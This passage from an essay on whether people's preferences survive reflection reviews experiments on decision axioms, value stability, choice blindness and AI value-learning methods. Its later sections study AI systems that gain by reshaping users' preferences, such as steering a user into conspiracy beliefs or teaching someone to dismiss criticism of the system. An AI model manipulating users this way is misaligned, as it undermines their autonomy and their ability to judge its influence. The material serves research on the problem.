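| Consistency | Having chosen A over B, always do so | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Having chosen A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Having chosen A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
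| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, swapping that part in both changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Having chosen A over B, still do so when both are mixed equally with C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

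When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard axiom, they usually kept the axiom and changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, but they do not claim that all are.

Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These people resembled Mara, who accepts a rule about midnight and breaks it on most evenings. An observer who inferred their rules from their choices would have been wrong about many of them.

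More than a third of the conflicts remained at the end, perhaps partly because people got tired. When giving up a rule cost nothing extra, people left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to resolve one and 40 per cent at their last. In a version where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to consider, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33 per cent at first to 65 per cent by the end. If fatigue is part of the reason, leaving a choice unchanged is poor evidence that a person stands by it.

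Changing a choice is not always good evidence either. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only independence and its reverse. People changed their gambles to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit the reversed rule equally often. Some of them must have deferred to whatever rule was on the screen or misunderstood it.

The online participants also answered puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, which psychologists use to measure how readily people stop and think. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit independence as to give it up (36 per cent against 17), while those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27 per cent against 30). If independence were a standard that everyone would accept on reflection, the more reflective people would probably have favoured it more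 strongly than the others. But puzzle scores may be a poor measure of how carefully somebody thought about a gamble.

### Why the results differ

Considering the axioms separately removes some of the disagreement. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data from Ohio. They objected that the original tests treated several choices by the same person as independent, and gave more weight to axioms that appeared in more problems. They confirmed that people prefer the standard axioms to the reversed ones, but found that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the standard version than the reversed one for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

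They found no such difference for independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle, so on this point the Ohio data match Slovic and Tversky's result. The finding for consistency is less informative because people had only seven conflicts with its reversed version.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. This time 78 per cent accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, which suggests that many were not paying close attention. On average, people who had broken the rule after accepting it corrected 21 per cent of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The original finding therefore holds for this rule, but the effect is much smaller than in the laboratory.

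Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the rule, or it may be so complicated that they can't see they have broken it even when someone points this out. A person who rejects the rule has a view that might survive further reflection, whereas someone who hasn't understood the conflict has yet to consider it. Neither the reanalysis nor the new experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

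How researchers present the rules also matters. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the reversed rules had made the standard ones look better. They also objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had let people revise their choices only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it. Someone who rejected a rule, broke it, and would have kept breaking it had no chance to say so.

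Their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, used four axioms and no reversed ones, and all participants could revise everything. The researchers also designed the gambles to show participants why they might want to break a rule. In one problem, the two options paid these amounts in euros, depending on a number that the computer drew.

| Option | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
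|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

The options offer the same chance of winning 30 euros, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of winning 9 euros and the second only a 38 per cent chance. Dominance therefore requires people to take the first. But anyone who takes it has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing and seeing that the second would have paid 30 euros. A person who wants to avoid that regret might knowingly take the second.

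Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person corrected her choices and ended up wanting the rule to choose for her. They counted it as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and did not want it to choose for her. Their main analysis covered 237 people and four of these rules, or axioms, which gives 948 cases. People did not break the rule in 59 per cent of cases, and 16 per cent were hard to classify. Of the remaining quarter, about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. Dominance was the exception, with about equal numbers of each.

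The 70 per cent figure probably overstates how often people reject the axioms. Someone who turns down a rule may agree with it but prefer to make her own choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out about their own design. If she also doesn't bother to revise anything, Herweg and colleagues will count her violation as intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design has the opposite bias, because it excludes the people most likely to object.

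Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball studied a more familiar decision in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, presenting the same problem in different ways, and then showed them where their answers were inconsistent. The revised choices generally conformed better to the axioms, except in one kind of problem where regret played a part. The investments were hypothetical, but the move towards consistency is encouraging because the students had to decide which of their own answers to keep.

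These experiments suggest that people often treat a violation as a slip when the rule is simple and they see no reason to break it. They are more likely to stand by the violation when the rule is complicated or when they can name something attractive about breaking it. The number of violations that survive reflection therefore depends partly on which attractions the experimenter points out.

### From gambles to values

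None of these axioms concerns what is worth having. A miser and a philanthropist can both obey transitivity. A person who corrects her choices between gambles to satisfy the axioms may have learned to pursue money consistently without learning whether she cares too much about it.

The experiments still resemble ordinary self-criticism, in that a person accepts a general standard, finds that what she did conflicts with it, and has to decide which to give up. Someone could show Mara her midnight rule and her 21 late evenings side by side on a screen in the same way. She might resolve to go to bed earlier, or decide that midnight was her parents' idea and that one o'clock suits her. She might also leave the conflict as it is, as people did with more than a third of the conflicts in Ohio.

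Research on phones and social media comes closer to Mara's situation. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used an app to record how about 2,000 American adults spent time on their phones. The app let some participants set daily limits on their own use of social media and similar apps, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits. Over 12 weeks, participants with this option used those apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without it, a reduction of about 16 per cent.

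Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Their estimate relies on a model that treats what people plan for later as the standard and extra use in the moment as a lapse. The same assumption separates the account of Mara as tempted at night from the one of her as guilty in the morning. It is more plausible here because people kept using the limits for weeks. But a person can keep limiting herself out of guilt for just as long, and nobody asked these participants to think through whether their time online was worthwhile.

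Smitha Milli and colleagues compared use with endorsement more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In early 2023 they showed about 800 Twitter users both posts chosen by the site's algorithm and recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked posts largely by how likely the user was to click, reply or otherwise engage. Of the political posts it chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed.

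The users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones. So what held their attention was often a fair guide to what they said they wanted, and was misleading mainly where anger was involved. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the posts contained less anger and hostility, but users might also have seen less from the other political side. Some might regret that on reflection. A quick rating records what someone endorses at that moment, and further reflection could overturn it.

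### Values over several years

Psychologists have much better evidence about whether values last. Many use Shalom Schwartz's list of values, which includes security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. People rate how important each value is to them, or how much they resemble someone who cares about it, and researchers ask them again years later.

Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley tracked the values of nearly 4,000 New Zealand adults over three years in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016). People largely kept their positions relative to one another, which researchers call *rank-order stability*. For example, someone who cared more about tradition than most people did at the start usually still did at the end.

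Rank-order stability measures whether people keep the same order relative to one another, so it can be perfect even when everyone's values have changed. Suppose three friends rate the importance of security at 3, 4 and 5, and three years later at 4, 5 and 6. All three ratings have risen, but their order is the same. Individuals can also change a good deal while the average stays the same. If the ratings had instead gone from 3, 4 and 5 to 5, 4 and 3, the order would have reversed but the average would still be 4.

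How a person criticises her own wants depends on how she ranks her values against one another. Mara could remain the most security-minded of her friends for thirty years while achievement gradually overtook security in her own ranking. To detect this change, researchers have to compare each person's ratings with her own earlier ones.

Even if her own ranking stayed the same, this would show only that it had persisted. A person with the aversion to divorce in Watson's example could give the same answers on a questionnaire for decades, because nothing in it prompts her to ask whether she still sees any point in the aversion.

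In *Values as Truisms* (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson suspected that people hold many of their values as truisms, which everyone around them accepts and which they have never had to defend. When they asked people to analyse their reasons for holding particular values, people changed their ratings of how important those values were. The effect disappeared when people first received supporting arguments to draw on. This suggests that a value can last for years partly because the person holding it has never examined it. It does not show that the person would abandon the value after examining it, since someone can rate a value slightly differently and still hold it.

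### When thinking about reasons goes wrong

When reflection changes people's attitudes, it may not improve them. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked students to look at two types of poster, some reproducing well-known paintings and others humorous, and to choose one to take home. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

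Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to live with. The student then chooses based on the reasons she could express, and her original preference returns once the poster is on her wall.

This counts against trusting the first attitude that reflection produces, but it does not show that the students had no attitude that would survive reflection. Wilson and colleagues judged the choice by what the students thought of it three weeks later, so they relied on a later and presumably better-informed opinion. Their result fits the possibility that five minutes of reflection can be worse than none, but that more reflection, with the poster on the wall, would correct the mistake.

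Experiments on *choice blindness* are more troubling, because they suggest that people can give reasons for views they do not hold. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate moral statements on a questionnaire. A trick with the paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so someone who had agreed that a practice was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. 69 per cent of participants failed to notice at least one reversal, and many, when asked to explain their answers, argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

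A later experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), found that such reversals can have lasting effects. People who accepted a false answer as their own moved towards it when asked again, and some of the change remained a week later. The change was larger when they had explained the false answer, so explaining it seems to have helped persuade them.

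This is a serious problem for any method that asks people to reflect and then records what they say. If a friend told Mara "you said the series mattered more to you than sleep", she might sincerely and sensibly defend that view even if she had never held it. If she still held it a week later, that would not be evidence that she had held it before the friend spoke.

### Tiberius's defence

Valerie Tiberius (*In Defense of Reflection*, 2013) replies to the psychologists that experiments like the one with the posters test whether people can analyse their reasons for liking something. She defends a different kind of reflection, in which people consider whether their values fit together and whether they can live by them. Mara might be hopeless at explaining why she enjoys the series and still see that she can't watch it until 1 a.m. every night and do well at work.

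This is a good answer to the poster experiment. Liking a poster is hardly a value, and nobody needs a reason to prefer a picture of water lilies. A sensible person might even conclude from Wilson's result that she should choose pictures without thinking too hard, which would itself be a reflective judgement about how to live.

Tiberius's reply is less effective against Maio and Olson, who asked about values. She can still say that they had people analyse their reasons and did not test how people fit their values together. But someone fitting her values together will often have to ask how much each one matters, which depends partly on why it matters. If asking why is enough to unsettle her, analysing reasons and fitting values together are not as separate as the reply requires.

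Choice blindness raises a further problem, because a person can't fit her values together if she is wrong about what they are. Tiberius could answer that ticking a box on a questionnaire is very different from having a value commitment, which shapes what a person plans and how she judges her life. A devoted parent probably couldn't be tricked into defending indifference to her children. The opinions that people failed to recognise may have mattered less to them, or they may never have settled them. That is plausible, but it limits the defence to values that already have a firm place in someone's life, and people most need to reflect on their less settled values.

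None of these experiments properly tested the kind of reflection Tiberius has in mind, which would take much longer than an hour in a laboratory. A researcher would have to ask Mara how sleep, work, the series and her parents' opinion of late nights fit together, leave her to think about it and try out her answer for a few months, and then ask her again in a different mood.

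## Methods for learning values people would keep on reflection

An assistant meant to act on Mara's values could not wait several months for each answer. It would need quicker evidence, such as the choices she makes when she is thinking clearly, what she says after a short conversation, or the instructions she writes down. Each is better evidence of some kinds of stability than of others.

### Leaving out suspect choices

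Economists can keep working from choices but leave out the ones they distrust. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe each choice by the options a person has and by its *ancillary conditions*. These are features of the situation, such as the order of dishes on a menu, that can change what she picks but have no bearing on which option is better for her. Their basic rule is that one option is better for her than another if she never picks the second when she could have the first, whatever the ancillary conditions. If her choices between the two conflict, the rule does not rank them.

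Mara's choices conflict, because she usually sets the lock in the morning and usually cancels it at night. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to exclude choices made when there is evidence that people misunderstand their options, for instance because they overlook or misremember something. Suppose the economist excludes late evenings because the cliffhanger makes Mara forget about the next day. The rule still gives no answer, because she left the lock off on six of the 30 mornings. He has to either treat those six as mistakes or go by what she does on most mornings.

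This method tests whether a preference depends on the moment, since the person has to choose the same option in every mood and setting that the economist includes. It can't show whether she would stand by her choice after thinking about it, so the leftover aversion to divorce in Watson's example could pass the test.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate what a person would have preferred without her errors. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. For Mara, an economist might estimate that the evening adds 2.23 to the pull of the episode, subtract this from the 0.85 preference for the episode inferred from her evening choices, and conclude that she really prefers sleep by 1.39 (the figures are rounded).

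In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this *preference purification* and criticise it for treating a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect attention, information and self-control, he might still feel more like cake when he sees the cake first, without making any mistake in reasoning. Removing his errors would leave two preferences, with nothing to show which is the real one. The same difficulty arises when reflection has several possible endpoints.

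The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without assuming that anyone has a rational agent inside. This seems right about factual mistakes. The man who books a skiing holiday and hates it had a false belief about what he would enjoy, and we can say what he would have chosen without that belief. But Mara knows at midnight how tired she will be. To purify her preference, the economist has to decide that her evening state is the distorted one, so the objection still fully applies to her case.

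That decision also exposes him to the charge of paternalism. An official who despises television could exclude the evenings, and a broadcaster could exclude the mornings by claiming that guilt clouds people's judgement. Bernheim and Rangel reply that exclusions need evidence about how people take in and use information, not just disapproval of what they choose. This rules out the crudest abuses, but there might well be evidence that both temptation and guilt narrow Mara's attention.

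A better defence is to let Mara say which of her states she trusts. She then decides what to exclude, but the method relies on her reflection as well as her choices. Sugden would stop searching for true preferences and instead judge policies by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they may want, even if they change their minds. That avoids paternalism, but it does not help an assistant decide whether to start the next episode.

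*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that such corrections require someone to decide what counts as full information or as a suspect condition, and that a theory of preference can't supply the answer. It adds that the corrections work only by removing obviously distorted preferences. For example, an economist who has excluded all of Mara's bad evenings still doesn't know why she wants to sleep.

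### Asking after a conversation

One way to learn which values a person would keep on reflection is to help her think before recording her view. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to learn, in five steps, what one person means by a value such as respect.

1. The person sees a few varied examples of a computer character's behaviour, and explains why each is or isn't respectful.
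2. The language model suggests which features she seems to be going by, and others she might consider.
3. She replies. If her view has changed, she goes back to the first step, and if not, she confirms that it is stable.
4. The system shows her further examples that it finds hard to classify, and she explains her verdicts.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges new examples on her behalf.

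In the fourth step, the system calculates the probability *p* that an example is respectful and the probability *q* that it is disrespectful, then picks the example with the highest 1 − |*p* − *q*|. An example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, so the system asks about the second.

Blair and colleagues tried this with 21 people at the University of Waterloo. The participants watched a character gather apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different character. Participants disagreed considerably about what respect required. One cared only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while others considered up to seven features. After conversations of about 16 minutes, the system predicted each participant's verdicts on new examples with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a version without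 the reflective dialogue. This measure gives respectful and disrespectful examples equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

A second study asked nine people how a self-driving car should act when it cannot avoid harming someone. The dialogue system scored 65 per cent and the version without dialogue scored 53, though with so few people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Ordinary pattern-learning programs scored higher, between 67 and 79 per cent, but they used 30 labelled examples from each person, while the dialogue system used six. In the apple study, such programs scored only 59 per cent when trained on one person's verdicts and 48 per cent when trained on everyone's. Dialogue therefore seems most useful when people differ over what a value means and examples are scarce.

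It is less clear that the conversation found values people would keep. Participants gave their test verdicts straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same ones a week later. The only check on stability under reflection was each participant's own statement that their view had settled, a prediction that could be wrong. Participants could also return to the first step at most once, and only seven of the 21 in the first study and one of the nine in the second did so.

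The system may also have persuaded participants to adopt its ideas. In interviews, several said that its suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection works, and it may be, but the choice-blindness experiments found that people can sincerely adopt an opinion that someone else attributes to them. A system that persuaded a participant to accept a definition would then predict her verdicts well, while a version that took no part in the discussion would predict them badly. Some of the nine-point gain could therefore have come from persuasion. To test this, researchers would have to give some participants different suggestions and check whether participants' definitions still agreed a month later.

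### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also have a chatbot interview people, but then ask them to compare values. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they treat values as criteria that people use in choosing and care about for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for catching up with a dear friend might check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

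Klingefjord and colleagues have a chatbot interview people about difficult questions that someone might put to an AI system, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion. The chatbot asks each participant what someone should pay attention to in order to answer well, and turns the reply into a *values card*. One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another about helping her find people with more experience of life. Participants then look at pairs of cards and say which is the wiser value for that situation. The researchers combine these judgements in a *moral graph*, where an arrow from one card to another means participants thought the second wiser.

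A representative sample of 500 Americans used this process on three divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values contributed by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had labelled these people experts.

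An arrow in the graph is some evidence that a value is unstable under reflection if people who held that value saw another and judged it wiser. The evidence is much weaker if most of the votes came from people who never held the first value, because the arrow may show only that they disagree with those who do. The approval figures don't resolve this, since someone can think a vote fair and still believe the majority is wrong. The comparisons could also run in a circle, like Mara's choices between the gym, the series and ringing her sister, and a single session can't show whether any of these judgements would last.

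Edelman and colleagues extend the idea from AI systems to the companies, markets and governments around them. In their example, a person wants meaningful connection with others, but the system that recommends posts records this as engagement, the company running it counts daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. To avoid losing what the person values in this way, Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would represent why people care about something and how it relates to their other values and to shared norms.

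Such a model should distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse after deliberation from one caused by pressure or manipulation. This is the right distinction, and it is better than their other contrast, between enduring values and fleeting preferences, because a smoker's craving may last for decades. But they describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few existing implementations, and so far it describes what a method should achieve more than how to achieve it.

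### Instructions compared with choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give a reason to doubt that an assistant should go by what people tell it, even if choices are poor evidence of values. They asked participants to choose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them in similar problems. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and their earnings could depend on how well the system did. Later they made 13 new choices.

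Ellis and Huang gave one copy of an AI system each person's earlier choices and another copy her written instructions, then compared both copies' predictions with her new choices. The table shows the average results for 267 people.

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |
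| A description that an AI system wrote from those choices | 73% |
| A standard economic model fitted to those choices | 75% |

Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match people's written instructions. The AI system's description did about as well as the choices themselves, so the relevant information can be put into words, but people weren't very good at doing so. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI system's description, and tended to mention the highest prize, while the AI system wrote about expected value.

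They also had little idea which kind of evidence worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, only 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which could easily be luck. So an assistant that always put Mara's words above her choices would assume a skill that many people lack. The advantage of choices was small, though, and instructions worked better for 28 per cent of people.

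The experiment measures success by what people went on to choose, so it doesn't test whether either kind of evidence reveals a reflective value. Suppose one assistant receives the record of Mara's 30 evenings, and another receives a note in which she wrote "I want to be asleep by midnight". If she behaves the same way for the next 30 evenings, the first can predict the episode every time and score 70 per cent, while the second predicts sleep and scores 30 per cent. They would get these scores whether or not she thinks staying up is foolish.

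The same problem may affect the gambles. Predictions based on choices outperformed those based on instructions by the most among people who often showed the pattern of choices Allais defended, or its reverse. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when predictions used instructions, and by 2.6 when they used choices. But when researchers show people such patterns in their own choices, some stand by them and others correct them. A system that copied the pattern would have suited Allais, but it would have repeated what Savage called an error in his own choices.

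Ellis and Huang leave for later research the cases in which words and choices diverge because people favour immediate rewards or want to look good. They note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases, so it is hard to say which system has served her better. People criticise their own wants most often in these cases.

### The value or what came with it

Even good evidence can mislead a learner that generalises from it wrongly. Suppose Mara turns down every late film for a month, and all of them happen to be horror films. An assistant could conclude either that she wants her sleep or that she dislikes horror. To find out which, it would have to offer her a late comedy or an early horror film.

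*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from preferences about style. Each model read about an invented user who always chose, for example, an AI system that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that stressed justice and wrote informally. The researchers then swapped the writing styles, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose the system that avoided harm and wrote informally or the one that stressed justice and wrote formally. The first answer follows the value and the second follows the style.

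Nine models based their predictions on the deeper value in only 30 per cent of about 105,000 trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Giving them 40 examples helped no more than giving them five. Telling them to use the deeper value raised the figure to 33 per cent, and having them reason step by step before answering lowered it to 25 per cent. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

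These answers were not strictly mistakes, because the examples fitted both explanations equally well, just as any behaviour fits many hypotheses about a person's values. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to expect a model to predict by the value. In a separate check, they told people which value a user favoured, and these people picked the matching option in 91 per cent of 200 trials. The models also did well at matching options to values when told which values were involved. They seem to struggle to work out the value from the choices, but the check on people doesn't show whether people would have done better at that.

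An assistant needs this ability to apply Mara's standards to a new situation. But the benchmark can't show whether a learner has found a value that someone would keep, because its users are invented and can't reflect. Ashkinaze and colleagues define deep values partly by Frankfurt's idea of what people want to want, and take their examples from lists of moral duties and basic values. A real person might have decided after careful thought that formal writing matters, but be attached to tradition only out of habit.

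### When the learner changes the person

The conversation about respect changed what some participants meant by it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a system can gain from such changes. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person has one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, her reward function depends on her *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change this state as well as the world.

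In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob would rate being shown one at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100. We can assume that doing nothing is worth 0 to him at first. If the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times in a row, the total depends on whether it is calculated from his ratings before or after he changes.

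| Whose ratings count | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start, for every step | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end, for every step | +1,000 |

With *n* steps, the middle row is −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is positive whenever *n* is more than 2. A system that scores each step by Bob's rating at the time will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist unless it interacts with him only very briefly. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using this rule, since each click reflects what the person is like when she clicks.

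Going by Bob's first ratings would protect him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories because he rated them highly at first. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that had learned what a patient wanted at the outset might go on encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question. Fixing the target at the start preserves a person's initial values, whether or not the person would keep them on reflection.

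Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which ratings should count. They find that each either rewards some objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might come to have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, and in many situations it is the only option that does.

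We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is objectionable. Suppose a friend takes Daniel to jazz concerts, and he rates the first at −100 and the later ones at +100. These figures are the same as Bob's, but most people would think the friend had done Daniel a favour. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing the story in an example, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence look desirable. Daniel's change seems legitimate because he could see what was happening and could have stopped it, but the model doesn't represent either fact.

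Carroll and colleagues also describe the reverse case, adapted from Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike the life once he had it. He would endorse the influence beforehand and regret it afterwards. Neither view should take priority just because it came first or last. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

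### Judging by the person's final preferences

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose limits on how the systems may do so. One limit is *reflective endorsement*. At the end of some period, the person looks back over everything that happened, including how her preferences changed, and judges it by the preferences she has then. The system passes if her dissatisfaction is below a set level.

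On its own, this limit allows a system to pass by altering the preferences that will be used to judge it. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and has no complaint, because he is delighted to have learned what he thinks is the truth. The cult that drugged Elsa might pass too. The name is also misleading, because a person's final preferences are only her latest ones, and she may not have reflected on them. If the period ended at midnight, Mara would be judging while the next episode loaded. Kanwal and Tran mention the option of requiring endorsement over a longer period, which would help with passing moods but not with lasting changes like Bob's.

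They don't rely on this limit alone, and another would probably protect Bob. It forbids a system from increasing the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, so convincing him of false conspiracy theories would break it. But it wouldn't rule out influences that work without falsehoods, such as Carlsmith's novel, which turns its readers into egoists but contains no errors.

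Another limit requires that a person's immediate wants, goals, sense of identity and values not conflict too much. This might even favour changing a person's values thoroughly. Mara feels torn because she wants the episode but values sleep, and a system could end the conflict by persuading her that sleep doesn't matter. A further limit requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what that person wants. This would discourage irreversible changes, but only if the system recognised that it was unsure.

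The most direct protection is *bounded influence*, which limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Kanwal and Tran's formula compares the person's *average* expected preferences with and without the system, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose Mara gives loyalty and candour equal weight, 0.5, and would go on doing so if left alone. If a system made her a fanatic for loyalty (1) or for candour (0), each with probability one half, the average would still be 0.5 and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would detect the change.

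Separating the system's influence from the person's own thinking is harder. In the earlier illustration with two endpoints, reflection took Mara to one extreme if her starting weight on loyalty was 0.45, and to the other if it was 0.55. If a system had nudged her from 0.45 to 0.55, a check made straight away would find her weight only 0.1 from where it would have been without the nudge. Eight rounds later the gap would be nearly 1, although she had done all the later thinking herself. A strict limit on influence might also forbid the concerts that taught Daniel to love jazz.

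Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point. They leave open which levels to permit and which baseline to use, but say that doing nothing is a poor baseline where people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

The test that Elsa faces after leaving the cult would improve on theirs. Someone would tell her exactly how she was influenced, give her time away from the influence, and ask whether she still holds the value. If the influence came from an AI system, the person explaining it should not rely on that system's account. The test could still fail if the system had changed how she responds to such news, for example by teaching her to dismiss all criticism of it. Asking her beforehand which kinds of influence she would accept would help in that case.

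### Preferences as the target

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend or value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers to see what researchers meant by human values. They report that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in. On this evidence, few researchers had asked whether people would endorse the preferences being recorded.

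Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work that cited four well-known papers, largely about training AI systems on human preferences, so the heavy reliance on preferences is not surprising. They also report that 53 per cent of the papers treated values as static, but two readers of the same paper agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time, so this figure is unreliable. Readers agreed more often, about 85 per cent of the time, on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

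*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. It rejects three common assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people. It proposes that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

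This would make some of the problems above less pressing. A good human assistant doesn't need a complete theory of Mara's values to know that he shouldn't secretly make her easier to please. If an AI system's role included a rule against doing that, it could follow the rule without settling whether her morning self or her evening self is the real one.

But the system would still need to learn a good deal about Mara to help her. A rule to respect her considered wishes doesn't determine whether it should start the next episode when she asks at ten to twelve, after telling it on Sunday not to. A standard can also win wide agreement without deserving it. Most people in Huck's town would have agreed that a helpful assistant should report a runaway slave, and an objection could have been expected only if the negotiation had included Jim.
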